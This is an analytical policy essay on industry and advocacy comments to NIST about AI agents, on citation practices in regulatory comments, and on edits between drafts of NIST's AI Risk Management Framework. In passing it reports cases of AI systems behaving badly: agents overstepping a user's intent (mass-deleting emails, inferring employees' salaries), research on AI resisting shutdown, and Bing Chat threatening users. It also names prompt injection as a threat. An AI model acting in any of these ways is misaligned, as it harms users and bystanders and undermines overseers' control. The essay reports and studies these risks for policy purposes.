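Extending the existing frameworks could still affect which risks NIST covers. Anthropic reviewed five NIST publications and concluded that they share the assumption that harm comes from an outside attacker or a person deliberately misusing the system. For instance, each of the seven examples in NIST's incident response guide begins with an attacker. If NIST adds a chapter on agents to documents like these without changing that assumption, it could leave out misaligned objectives again. That may be why both Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Wallsten and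 Oh Lam, told NIST that its definition of a security incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

The agreement among the letters is also less independent than a count would suggest. TechNet and CCIA both offered aviation rules as a model and endorsed the same industry principles from the Coalition for Secure AI. Both praised the same British testing software, recommended the same kind of secure hardware, asked for a national privacy law and advised the government to buy from several vendors. The overlap may come from shared members or from staff working from the same public material.

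TechNet's letter also resembles Anthropic's in places. Both describe "well-functioning" agents that do harm within their permissions, and both recommend that policy draw on data about how people actually use agents. A researcher who counted all three letters as independent support for the same position could easily count one company's ideas more than once.

### Who answered the question about testing

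Question 3, on how to assess an agent's security, is most relevant to which evaluations the government writes. NIST said responses might inform its work on evaluation methods, and it put parts 3(a) and 3(b) on its priority list.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's index, six of eleven trade association filings skipped Question 3. They came from CTA, BSA, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the telecoms associations CTIA and USTelecom, and the two bankers' groups, which filed together. CCIA, TechNet, ACT, ITI and the Digital Chamber, a blockchain association, answered it.

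Six of the first 22 companies in the index skipped the question about testing (counting CrowdStrike's two submissions as one), so associations skipped it about twice as often as companies did. With numbers this small, a few mistakes in the index would change the result, and the letters show that it does contain mistakes.

CTA fits its entry well. It mentioned "model validation" among the controls in one of its own standards, but didn't propose a way to assess agents. The bankers fit theirs less well. ABA Banking Journal reports that they wanted a "nutrition label" for agents, with a standard set of information for buyers' checks and more detail where the risk is higher. This effectively answers Question 3(b), which asked what information would help someone assess a particular agent.

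BSA is a borderline case because it recommended monitoring agents' behaviour in real time, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Question 3(a) also asked how to detect incidents after deployment. Reclassifying BSA and the bankers would leave four of the eleven associations in the original group, and the entries for CTIA, USTelecom and SIIA need the same check against the letters. The eleven are also only a selection, since ICBA's *Letter to NIST Concerning AI Agents* (2026) describes a response from the Independent Community Bankers of America that doesn't appear in the index.

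The index is just as unreliable for the big developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Google as addressing "primarily 1 and 2", yet they say in their summary that Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. They list nothing under Question 3 for Anthropic either, though Anthropic, in its answer to 1(d), asked CAISI to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks that would let the whole field measure agent security consistently. The index also omits Anthropic's answers to 1(d), 1(e) and 4(e).

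Some of this is the commenters' fault. NIST told them to specify which questions they were answering, but TechNet arranged its letter under its own recommendations and CTA used no headings. Anyone indexing those letters has to guess which questions they address, so a missing entry under Question 3 doesn't necessarily mean that a commenter opposed testing or had nothing to say about it.

The letters give more detail on the tests the companies wanted. TechNet called evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas in agent security. It asked for voluntary benchmarks and for tests of a whole agent doing realistic work, with its tools connected and an adversary trying to mislead it. CCIA said the lack of standardised testing was a significant barrier to adoption, but warned that compulsory public disclosures could reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers. ACT proposed a short checklist for small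 companies, covering what an agent can do, where it operates, what it can access, who oversees it and what documentation exists.

Anthropic also thought most security testing focused too much on the model. But it was more cautious about government standards for finished products, because products change quickly and vary so much. It told NIST to develop such standards only if the agency had the resources to keep up and a clear idea of what they would add. TechNet's whole-agent tests and Anthropic's caution could lead NIST to different programmes, so summarising the comments as "industry wants better evaluations" leaves out a choice NIST has to make.

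TechNet also asked for security controls to reflect how people actually use agents "rather than hypothetical worst cases", which could affect the choice of risks. Data on real use would help NIST avoid testing for problems that hardly ever arise. It would also tend to lower the priority of rare but severe failures, which usage data is worst at revealing.

### Three tests for an omission

Three questions help to tell an omission from mere silence:

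1. Did the agency ask about the risk?
2. Did others raise it in the same docket?
3. Does the same organisation raise it elsewhere, for instance in its safety framework or in the risk warnings it gives investors?

If the agency asked about a risk, the scope of the request doesn't explain a commenter's silence on it. If others raised the risk, it could evidently be discussed in that docket. If the organisation discusses the risk elsewhere, it knows about it and takes it seriously enough to write down. Even all three together would not reveal a motive, since an association might leave out a subject simply because its members disagree about it.

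The last question is hard to answer about trade associations. A developer's safety framework or a listed company's report to investors shows what that company worries about, but an association may not share every member's view.

Misaligned objectives meet the first two tests. NIST named them only in the background section of its notice, but several commenters discussed them, Anthropic at the greatest length. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete emails from last month and from a particular person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes every email that fits either. In another, an agent without access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Nobody hacked either agent, and both stayed within their permissions.

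Anthropic called such failures "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions, and asked NIST to develop terms for them as a basis for later measurement. TechNet mentioned "well-functioning but misaligned" agents, but only as a reason to give agents traceable identities. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), proposes ways to detect agents that depart from their authorised purpose while holding valid credentials. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, linked to research on AI systems that resist being shut down.

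CTA did not discuss misaligned objectives. The threats it listed from its own standard were poisoned documents, prompt injection and untrustworthy tool outputs, all of which come from outside the model. CCIA came closer, warning that agents might misread one another and recommending ways to reverse "unwanted trajectories", but it did not include misaligned objectives among the threats it described. In a passage about claims that AI agents are becoming conscious, it wrote that these systems match patterns "instead of having independent agency".

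CTA and CCIA could therefore have discussed misaligned objectives, as other commenters did. But neither letter contains evidence that the association treats the risk as serious elsewhere. CCIA may just doubt that agents have objectives in any meaningful sense, and CTA's letter is only three pages long, so it leaves out most things. Both letters seem to meet two of the tests for an omission, but the third is unproven. More surprisingly, a leading developer pressed the issue harder than the trade associations did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were simply hiding their worst risks.

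Harm to third parties is a less clear case. In Question 4(c), NIST asked about agents' dealings with people who aren't using them, but it didn't make that question a priority. The same question also covered websites, machinery and other agents, and the companies mostly wrote about those. Anthropic's answer is about the outside software that agents connect to. TechNet wrote about merchants and payment processors, and mentioned consumers mainly as parties to a purchase.

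Commenters who addressed 4(c) but wrote only about businesses and software could also have discussed bystanders, as other comments show. The employees in Anthropic's salary example are third parties, though the company used them to illustrate a different point. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a little-known organisation, rejects the security framing as "dangerously incomplete", arguing that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm.

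ACT's letter shows why the third test can't stand alone. ACT attached its general AI principles, in which it calls harmful bias "one of the more pressing issues" and mentions marginalised groups, but its answers to NIST don't discuss bias. Although ACT clearly knows about the risk, the omission counts as silence because NIST hadn't asked about bias and ACT didn't hide its view, which it sent to the agency in the same file.

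Labour effects also fail the first test. NIST asked about security and its notice doesn't mention jobs, so a letter that ignores unemployment proves nothing. But the scope of the request is only a partial excuse, because the letters did discuss economic effects when they were good. CTA wrote that agents could generate $450 billion to $650 billion in extra annual revenue by 2030 and cut operating costs by 30 to 50 percent, but didn't mention how much of the saving might come from employing fewer people.

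Anthropic likewise reported that its staff were two to three times as productive as a year earlier. It also cited its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI's economic effects, so it studies the broader subject elsewhere. None of the main positions that Wallsten and Oh Lam drew from the docket concerns job losses. An official who relied on these letters to understand the economics would learn about the benefits but not the harms, even though nobody had withheld an answer.

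NIST didn't ask directly about competition. Wallsten and Oh Lam write in their roundup that ACT was the only filer to raise it directly, but other letters did too. ACT warned that guidance can shut out small firms if it is written as though every firm had a large company's resources. TechNet warned that "pay to play" schemes for identifying agents could lead to "reduced competition" and tie customers to a few suppliers. Anthropic argued that letting a few gatekeepers control agents' tools would undermine competition between AI labs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2026) wanted officials to update a competition-law policy so that companies could share threat information more freely.

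So at least these filers did discuss competition, but they were selective about which threats to it they described. TechNet wanted protection from intermediaries that might block agents or charge them fees. Anthropic praised open protocols, including one it had developed and then donated to the Linux Foundation. Both may be right, but the dangers they described come from other companies' businesses.

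### A crowded market and a single design

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that companies could capture NIST's work on agents, at least for now, because they think no layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the whole framework. The comments came from model developers, cloud companies, sellers of identity systems, makers of monitoring tools and others.

That is a good argument against domination by one company, and the disagreements over identity and testing support it. It is a weaker argument against influence by the industry as a whole. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of the industry's interest, which many rival firms can share. The associations' members compete with each other and still agreed on voluntary, flexible guidance. The range of companies that wrote in is also weak evidence about market power, because a docket can include dozens of firms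 from a layer of the industry that two or three of them control.

Wallsten and Oh Lam are more worried about what happens once NIST picks a technical design. Many commenters wanted each agent to have a verifiable identity, so that a website or bank can tell who sent it and what it may do. Several promoted their own approach. For example, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. If NIST adopts one company's design, every rival has to build to it, and that company gains a lasting advantage. Certification schemes could have the same effect.

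Keeping the guidance voluntary might not prevent this. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. A small developer could then be unable to get insurance without following the standard, even though it is voluntary. They don't claim that agent standards will necessarily harm competition, but they want NIST to examine the question openly while it writes the standards.

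The two halves of their argument are compatible. A fragmented market may stop any one company from dictating the list of risks, while leaving plenty of room for one to get its preferred version of a technical detail adopted. Someone looking for industry influence in this docket should therefore read the proposals for agent identity at least as closely as the paragraphs on risk. TechNet seems to have seen the danger, since it asked for identity standards that work across different companies' systems and don't depend on costly certificates or private registries.

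## What evidence commenters cite

The companies and associations in the agents docket wanted similar things from NIST, but a request can be backed by a peer-reviewed paper, a court ruling, a company blog post or just the writer's word. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that in US federal dockets, letters from businesses cited fewer sources than letters of the same length from universities, advocacy groups or trade associations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the industry influenced AI policy by supplying officials with more information than anyone else can.

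### Counting the citations

The team searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model", reviewed 208 results, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, then removed duplicates and files without readable text, which left 2,664. One regression lists only 26 dockets for those 2,664 comments, so the filters may have removed every comment from the other 14.

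Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. The model found just over 80% of the links, footnotes and references, and about a fifth of those it returned didn't match the human annotations. The final count was 26,540 citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government resources and 6% to legal sources.

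The model had instructions to ignore documents that a commenter only mentioned. If a company discussed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for three pages without a link or footnote, the model would not count the framework as a citation.

Tran and colleagues put trade associations and coalitions in their own category, which avoids the worst problem with the Harvard count of the Action Plan docket. But their "business" category covers companies of every kind, so it can't show how the leading AI developers behave. A second language model assigned organisations to standard industry codes, and it was right for only 84 of the 100 in a test set.

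### Firms and their associations

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many each type of commenter would include at the same length. The regression also adjusted for organisations that cite heavily wherever they write and for dockets where comments contain more citations than elsewhere. A typical business letter contained about four citations. The table gives the other groups' rates as multiples of the business rate, with the 95% confidence interval for the total.

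| Type of commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | No clear difference | About 3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | About 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | About 3.4 | About 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | About 8 | No clear difference |

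Associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did (3.33 times in the paper's main results) and government resources more than twice as often. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited research. Tran and colleagues suggest that they divide the work, with companies writing informally about their own concerns and leaving their associations to make legal arguments to regulators.

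That is plausible, but the regression compares group averages and doesn't match companies with the associations they belong to. The same averages could appear without any coordination, because associations employ more people who know regulatory law. A better test would compare each company's letter with its associations' letters in the same docket. Legal sources were also a small part of the total, so associations cited few of them even at three times the business rate.

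A letter with few citations may still contain a lot of information. A company often has no published paper to cite for what it learned from its own tests, as with Anthropic's list of threats to agents. Tran and colleagues are more critical, suggesting that some commenters rely on "assertion or on the authority of the commenter itself". Both descriptions could fit the same letter. An official can look up a cited paper but usually has to take a company's word for an unpublished test, so missing citations are a problem for the agency even if the whole letter is true.

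### Who cites their own work

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite themselves more than other commenters did. They counted a self-citation when a commenter linked to its own website or cited a paper by someone at its organisation. About half of the business comments contained at least one self-citation, but after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no type of commenter differed reliably from any other in how often it did this.

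Just 38 commenters made 54.8% of the self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Some of this concentration may arise because organisations that file long letters in many dockets have more chances to cite themselves. But large differences between organisations remained after the team adjusted for length and total citations.

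The researchers also analysed citations to research papers that they could match to a database. Businesses cited their own papers 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64.1%) were to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The figure was 48.6% for civil society and 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues offer this as a lead for further study, and it would be unfair to make much of it. Preprints made up 41.9% of all research citations, and businesses were no more likely than others to cite them after accounting for length and differences between organisations.

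In the paper's data, universities' own papers made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. This contradicts the statement in its discussion section that businesses "most often refer to their own research".

A bigger weakness is that their definition of self-citation leaves out funding and membership. A company's citation of a university paper it paid for doesn't count unless one of the company's employees is an author. Nor does a trade association's citation of a member company's paper, which may help explain why associations' self-citation rate for research was only 1.6%. These gaps matter in AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reproduces earlier findings that a large majority of computer science academics have worked for big technology companies or received funding or awards from them.

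### Food and tobacco companies' sources

Health researchers have examined who funded the sources that companies cite, and the results look much worse for industry. Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021), in *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, examined 26 submissions from food and soft drink associations to World Health Organization (WHO) consultations. The associations made 114 factual claims about the effects of regulation and its alternatives, and gave identifiable evidence for only 56 of them. Of the 39 different sources they cited, 13 had industry funding and another 13 had industry links, such as an author who had recently taken the industry's money.

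*‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* gives similar figures for a British consultation on standardised cigarette packaging. Of the 74 sources that tobacco companies cited, 35 had financial connections to the industry, and none of those 35 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Lauber and colleagues studied only industry submissions, so their figures don't show that companies use evidence worse than campaigners do. They say explicitly that the study didn't make that comparison, but Tran and colleagues cite it as though it had.

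Better comparative evidence comes from New Zealand. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* (Hardie, McCool and Freeman, 2022) compared 36 submissions on e-cigarette law from health organisations with 21 from tobacco and e-cigarette companies and groups they funded. Peer-reviewed work made up 64% of the sources cited by health organisations and 37% of those cited by industry. Sources with tobacco industry connections made up 4.3% and 15.5% respectively.

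*Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) reports a similar pattern in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had asked about limits on flavoured e-cigarettes. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that weren't peer reviewed and had conflicts of interest. However, the study compared opponents with supporters, and opponents can include people outside the industry.

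As in these studies, businesses commenting on AI cited less research than universities or civil society organisations did. The AI results don't show that AI companies rely on their own work more than others do, but the figures might be quite different under a definition like the one Lauber and colleagues used, which counts funding and other financial links.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

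Tran and colleagues interpret their results using roles that Roger Pielke, a scholar of science policy, devised for experts who advise governments. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke defines an issue advocate as someone who tries to reduce the available choices, often to one, and an honest broker as someone who clarifies or expands them. He compares the honest broker to a travel website, which tells people what they could do without telling them what they should do.

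Using Pielke's roles, Tran and colleagues call businesses issue advocates because they cited less than other organisations and relied mostly on websites. They call civil society organisations honest brokers because those groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses did. They see universities and government bodies as closer to science arbiters, who answer factual questions for decision makers.

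However, Pielke's roles depend on how an expert treats the options, and Tran and colleagues didn't record which options each letter supported. They acknowledge this and treat citations as a sign of a letter's capacity to broaden or narrow the evidence in front of an agency. Citations aren't a very good sign, because an advocacy group can cite sixty varied sources in support of one ban, while a company can describe four ways to test a model without citing anything. Pielke also warns about the "stealth issue advocate", who hides advocacy behind science and would presumably cite many scientific sources.

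The labels also imply more blame than the theory supports. Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. A review of his book in American Scientist (2008) went further, arguing that experts sometimes serve the public best by narrowing the options. Its example was Britain's 1984 Warnock report, which offered a politically acceptable compromise on embryo research by allowing experiments only in the first 14 days.

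Judging what a citation contributes to an argument requires reading the source as well as the letter. Lauber and colleagues checked the peer-reviewed papers cited in their sample this way. Only six of the 114 claims rested on research that was both peer reviewed and independent of the industry, and all six misrepresented that research to some degree.

The International Council of Beverages Associations cited a study of the soft drink tax in Berkeley, California, as evidence that the tax had made people consume more calories. The study had found that sales of sugary drinks fell by 9.6% and water sales rose by 15.6%. The council used figures from people's own reports of what they drank, in which the fall in sugary drinks wasn't statistically significant.

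The council made all six claims. It also submitted some of the longest and most heavily referenced responses, so counting citations would have made it look like one of the best-informed commenters in the sample.

Organisations can cite the same source accurately and still draw opposite conclusions. Hardie and colleagues looked at how organisations used three popular sources on smoking and vaping among young New Zealanders. All three industry organisations that cited them, and four health organisations, argued that youth vaping was negligible or was helping to reduce smoking. Another 14 health organisations used the same sources to argue that too many young people were vaping or that youth smoking was rising.

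Tran and colleagues didn't analyse the context of each citation either. Their data would look the same whether a company cited a paper on prompt injection to ask NIST for a new test or to argue that existing defences are good enough. The most serious gap for a study of who sets the risk agenda is that they didn't sort citations by risk, so we can't tell whether companies supply evidence on cyberattacks and neglect, say, discrimination.

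### Why citation counts can't rule out information capture

Tran and colleagues found little support for information capture through comments alone, because businesses didn't supply more technical information than other commenters or cite formal literature at higher rates. They don't rule out company influence, since companies can also use lobbying, testimony to Congress and the media. They suggest that any risk of capture through comments comes from the few organisations that repeatedly cite themselves, whatever their sector.

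This is good evidence against the claim that companies bury agencies in academic papers. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's mechanism, which depends on the total amount of information participants send, because Tran and colleagues deliberately held length constant. Businesses were also the largest group in their data, so business letters could take up a lot of an official's time even with few footnotes per page. A direct test would add up the pages from each side and check whether smaller groups stopped commenting as the record grew.

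A company may also gain an advantage from information it never publishes. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft didn't publish a report on what had gone wrong, so commenters had none to cite.

Casper and colleagues also argue that demands for "evidence-based" policy can delay the rules that would force companies to disclose evidence. Tran and colleagues draw on this argument to accuse AI companies of inconsistency, because they call for evidence but cite so little. The accusation would be stronger if Tran and colleagues had checked whether the companies that call for evidence are the ones that cite little. The calls come from a mixed group that includes academics and members of Congress.

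Tran and colleagues excluded mass comment campaigns because earlier research had found that they have little measurable effect on final rules. But Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* describes a case in which volume seems to have mattered. Researchers there examined 246,808 comments on the FDA's proposed bans on menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars. Form letters made up 97% of the menthol comments, and about 46% of those letters contained material traceable to tobacco companies. Andrea Villanti, who led the study, said officials had used the volume of comments as a reason to delay.

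Nothing in the AI data shows that technology companies have run such a campaign. The near-identical letters that Tran and colleagues reproduce as an example came from people in the animation business protesting against AI companies.

The team also kept only dockets that led to a government response, which it took as a sign that the agency had seriously engaged with the comments. That makes sense for a study of evidence, but it excludes the cases most relevant to Bachrach and Baratz's argument, in which an agency asked about a risk, met resistance from companies and quietly dropped the subject.

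Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether officials used the sources, partly because many of the dockets haven't produced any regulation. Stuckler, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence*, came closer to measuring an effect by comparing the draft and final versions of a WHO guideline on sugar. They used software to score both versions against submissions from seven organisations related to the sugar industry and ten public health organisations. The guideline moved only slightly towards the industry's position, from 0.25 to 0.24 on their scale, which they linked to more frequent use of the word "low" to describe the quality of the evidence.

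## What changed between drafts of AI guidance

Stuckler and colleagues used software to compare two versions of a sugar guideline. A reader can compare versions of AI guidance by hand, taking one commenter's request at a time and checking the same passage in the next version. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework suits this method because NIST published two drafts and the comments on each, and some commenters sent replacement wording.

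NIST published an initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in March 2022. It published a second draft in August and accepted public comments until 29 September. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, followed in January 2023.

In the gradings below, "adopted" means that the final text contains the requested wording or a close equivalent. "Partly adopted" means that NIST took some of the request, or added a qualification that changes its effect. "Refused" means only that the request is not in the final text, since NIST may never have discussed some of the requests.

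### One paragraph, three sets of edits

Near the start of the second draft, NIST wrote that managing AI risk is "not unlike managing risk for other types of technology". Amazon copied that sentence into the replacement paragraph it sent NIST, so the sentence does not show that Amazon wanted NIST to play down what is different about AI. NIST had made a similar point in March, before Amazon proposed this edit.

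Amazon proposed smaller changes. NIST had written that AI systems can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable outcomes". Amazon wanted to put "Without proper controls" before this and add that, with proper controls, AI could be used to "fix" such outcomes. It explained that NIST should mention the positive effects too.

In the final version, NIST's warning begins "Without proper controls", and the next sentence reads "With proper controls, AI systems can mitigate and manage inequitable outcomes." This request counts as adopted because NIST took Amazon's structure, though not the word "fix". The edit changes the emphasis. In August NIST described unfair outcomes as something AI systems can cause, and by January it had added the condition that the systems lack proper controls.

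In its second draft, NIST wrote that AI brings risks requiring "specific consideration". Avanade, a technology consultancy, suggested that "unique" might be a better word. In the final version, NIST dropped the phrase "not unlike" and wrote that AI's risks are "in many ways unique".

Avanade also complained about a convoluted sentence on the lack of a "useful mathematical representation" of how AI systems behave. NIST cut it from the opening, although Amazon had kept it in its own rewrite. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had asked NIST to keep the broader point that current methods of measuring AI risk are inadequate, and NIST did so in a later passage on measurement.

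Two companies and a research group each got some of what they wanted from the same paragraph. NIST itself wrote the "not unlike" sentence, which might have looked like industry's contribution, and that sentence was later removed.

### Who is responsible for the finished system

Amazon proposed a passage explaining that developers, who build AI models, and deployers, who use them, can see risk differently. NIST's final text shares 21 consecutive words with Amazon's, starting with "An AI developer who makes AI software available", which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

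In its next sentence, Amazon said the deployer was responsible for creating a trustworthy system for its particular use. NIST accepted Amazon's description of the problem but rejected this conclusion. It left the sentence out and wrote instead that "All involved AI actors share responsibilities" for designing, developing and deploying such a system.

That conclusion probably mattered more to Amazon than the description. A company that sells AI models to thousands of customers would benefit from official guidance that holds those customers responsible for making the models trustworthy. NIST's staff evidently separated the useful observation from the self-serving part.

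ITI, the technology trade association, raised a related concern that developers of general-purpose AI can't control every use of it. In its final version, NIST acknowledged that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used". But it kept designers, developers and deployers as separate roles, although ITI had suggested simplifying them.

Amazon also wanted to add that developers and deployers may have different ideas of fairness. NIST widened the point to cover all the qualities it wanted in a trustworthy AI system, from accuracy to privacy. It also accepted, almost word for word, an Amazon sentence on the need to balance these qualities according to how the system will be used.

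### Softer language about harm

In its second draft, NIST defined safety partly as not causing "physical or psychological harm" and attributed the definition to a technical specification from ISO and the IEC. Amazon pointed out that the specification does not contain that phrase. NIST corrected the quotation, and the final definition covers danger to human life, health, property or the environment.

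This was a fair correction that any careful reader might have made, but it also removed psychological harm from the definition of a safe AI system, in a document that companies would use to decide what to check for. NIST could have fixed the quotation and mentioned psychological harm in its own words. In a simple count of adopted requests, this would look like any other technical correction, but it could have had more effect on the risk agenda than most.

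Amazon objected to another passage as "alarmist". NIST had written that AI can spread bias at a speed and scale "far beyond the traditional discriminatory practices" of people and institutions. Amazon wanted this removed because humans have a long history of discrimination too. NIST partly adopted the request. The final version drops the comparison with people and makes the weaker claim that AI can "potentially increase the speed and scale of biases".

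NIST's second draft omitted a passage on fairness that ITI had asked it to clarify. According to ITI (2022), the initial draft said that "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence", even if the system passes statistical tests for fairness. ITI complained that NIST seemed to expect companies to do more than reduce harmful bias but didn't explain what else they should do. It asked NIST to distinguish more clearly between fairness and the absence of bias.

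Even with the omission, the guidance still suggested in places that some systems shouldn't be built. NIST still told organisations to make a "go/no-go decision" after studying a system's likely effects. It also kept its advice to stop development and deployment safely when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Researchers at UC Berkeley had supported the part of the second draft on which risks need the most urgent attention, and NIST kept that too.

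### What ITI got by asking again

ITI's comments are especially useful for this kind of comparison because ITI made some of the same requests repeatedly. In its answer to the original request for information, ITI (2021) asked NIST to recognise that some AI risks can't be measured effectively, and that this shouldn't prevent innovation. By April 2022 it had made the request more precise, asking NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the system poses "high or infinite risk". NIST left this out of the second draft, and ITI asked again.

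ITI wanted to stop people from treating missing data as evidence of danger. NIST eventually included this point but broadened it. NIST wrote that an unmeasured risk doesn't imply "either a high or low risk", which also warns against treating missing data as evidence of safety. NIST didn't adopt ITI's other argument, that missing data shouldn't justify halting a technology.

In a neighbouring request, ITI asked NIST to mention the "lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". NIST used the same phrase without the word "industry", which means that agreement among companies alone wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

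From the concept paper onwards, ITI also wanted NIST to separate AI systems that affect people from those that don't, such as systems that analyse weather data or spot defects on a factory floor. It argued that applying the same requirements to both would add a burden without a matching benefit. NIST eventually accepted that systems which interact directly with humans may deserve more attention at first, but warned that the others "can have downstream safety or social implications". That warning limits how much a company can save by putting a system in the less urgent group.

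ITI asked NIST to encourage developers to try different transparency tools, such as documents that describe what a model can do. It also asked NIST to discuss the limits of transparency, because badly designed requirements could be expensive and uninformative. NIST adopted the first request almost verbatim and added that transparency measures should take account of a company's resources and "the need to safeguard proprietary information". Neither point was in the second draft's section on transparency.

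ITI's larger structural requests failed. In 2021 it asked NIST to leave governance, such as the make-up of development teams and ways for people to seek redress, out of the first version of the framework. NIST instead made "Govern" one of the framework's four main functions. ITI also asked, in three successive rounds, for a fifth function, "Respond", for dealing with incidents. NIST kept incident response within the "Manage" function.

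It also refused to provide criteria for deciding how risky a particular use of AI is, which ITI had been requesting since 2021. Organisations without an existing rule to follow still have to define a reasonable level of risk for themselves. The trade association wanted more detailed guidance than the government was willing to write, so industry doesn't always push for vagueness. But criteria written with ITI's help might have let companies classify many of their products as low risk.

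### Companies also asked for more risks

Some industry requests broadened the framework. ITI asked NIST to pay more attention to foreseeable uses of AI that its designers didn't intend. In the final version, NIST added "anticipating risks of the use of AI systems beyond intended use" to the benefits of its "Map" function, in which an organisation studies a system's setting and possible effects. ITI had wanted a fuller discussion, including how likely such uses are, so the request counts as partly adopted.

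Avanade objected that the second draft covered the security of an AI system's data but not of the system itself, and NIST corrected this. Avanade also raised AI's energy use and environmental effects in its comments on both drafts. NIST added the "energy and environmental implications" of heavy computing to the final version, but as a risk that AI shares with other software. Avanade had wanted NIST to treat these effects as known consequences, with no need to estimate their probability, since data centres are certain to use electricity.

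Avanade also objected to NIST's claim that building trust would help preserve civil liberties and rights, pointing out that preserving them helps build trust. In the final version, NIST wrote that managing risks makes systems more trustworthy, which in turn builds public trust. It is difficult to see what Avanade would gain commercially from this change, which improved the framework.

These examples support the view that at least part of what companies sent was useful expertise. They also make a total of "industry wins" hard to interpret, because it would count a correction like this one together with Amazon's attempt to make deployers responsible.

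### Requests from outside industry

NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists companies such as Accenture, BlackBerry and Amazon Web Services alongside the American Civil Liberties Union, the Bipartisan Policy Center and several individuals.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022) asked for stronger ways to hold companies accountable and for standards on data minimisation, the practice of collecting and keeping no more personal data than necessary. NIST's final version mentioned "data minimizing methods", which the second draft's privacy section had not, but it presented them as techniques that can support privacy, which is much weaker than the standard EPIC wanted.

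The American Civil Liberties Union wanted people affected by AI to be "key decision-makers" throughout a system's life. NIST named "potentially impacted individuals and communities" in its final text, but put them in a separate audience that "informs the primary audience" of designers, developers and users. They can advise, but the organisation building or using the system makes the decision.

The table sets a selection of requests beside the final wording.

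| Who asked | Request | NIST's final version | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Say that AI with proper controls can "fix inequitable outcomes" | "mitigate and manage inequitable outcomes" | Adopted |
| Amazon | Give deployers responsibility for a trustworthy system | "All involved AI actors share responsibilities" | Refused |
| Amazon | Delete the "speed and scale" comparison with human discrimination | AI can "potentially increase the speed and scale of biases" | Partly adopted |
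| ITI | Unmeasured risk isn't "high or infinite risk" | "either a high or low risk" | Partly adopted |
| ITI | Encourage developers to "test out different types of transparency tools" | "test different types of transparency tools" | Adopted |
| ITI | Add a "Respond" function | Govern, Map, Measure and Manage only | Refused |
| EPIC | Include data minimisation standards | Mentions "data minimizing methods" | Partly adopted |
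| ACLU | Make affected communities "key decision-makers" | They belong to an audience that "informs the primary audience" | Refused |

A success rate calculated from these rows would be misleading, because they are a selection and the requests differ enormously in size. Groups that ask for minor wording changes will nearly always do better than groups that ask for power. ITI and Amazon often sent sentences that NIST could paste in, while the ACLU wanted to change who makes decisions.

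Companies may be better placed to send small, usable edits, which require knowing the draft well, following the technical standards it cites and having time to write replacement text. ITI had told NIST in 2021 that it strongly supported all the attributes planned for the framework, including that it should be voluntary and non-prescriptive. Because ITI already agreed with the basic design, it could use its letters to comment on details. The ACLU disagreed with part of that design, so many of the changes it would have valued most couldn't be made through line edits.

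### Why a match isn't proof

Several organisations can ask for the same change. ITI and Amazon both wanted NIST to connect its framework more clearly to ISO's standards on AI risk, and each supplied a comparison of the two. NIST didn't add the section Amazon had drafted, but it published a separate "crosswalk" alongside the framework, according to Jones Day's *U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Even if the crosswalk was a response to comments, ITI, Amazon or anyone else who had asked for the same thing could claim credit for it.

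NIST may also have planned a change before it received a request. ITI asked for a "roadmap" of future work, and NIST released one with the final framework. But NIST had already produced roadmaps for its privacy and cybersecurity frameworks, as ITI pointed out, so it could easily have produced this one without being asked.

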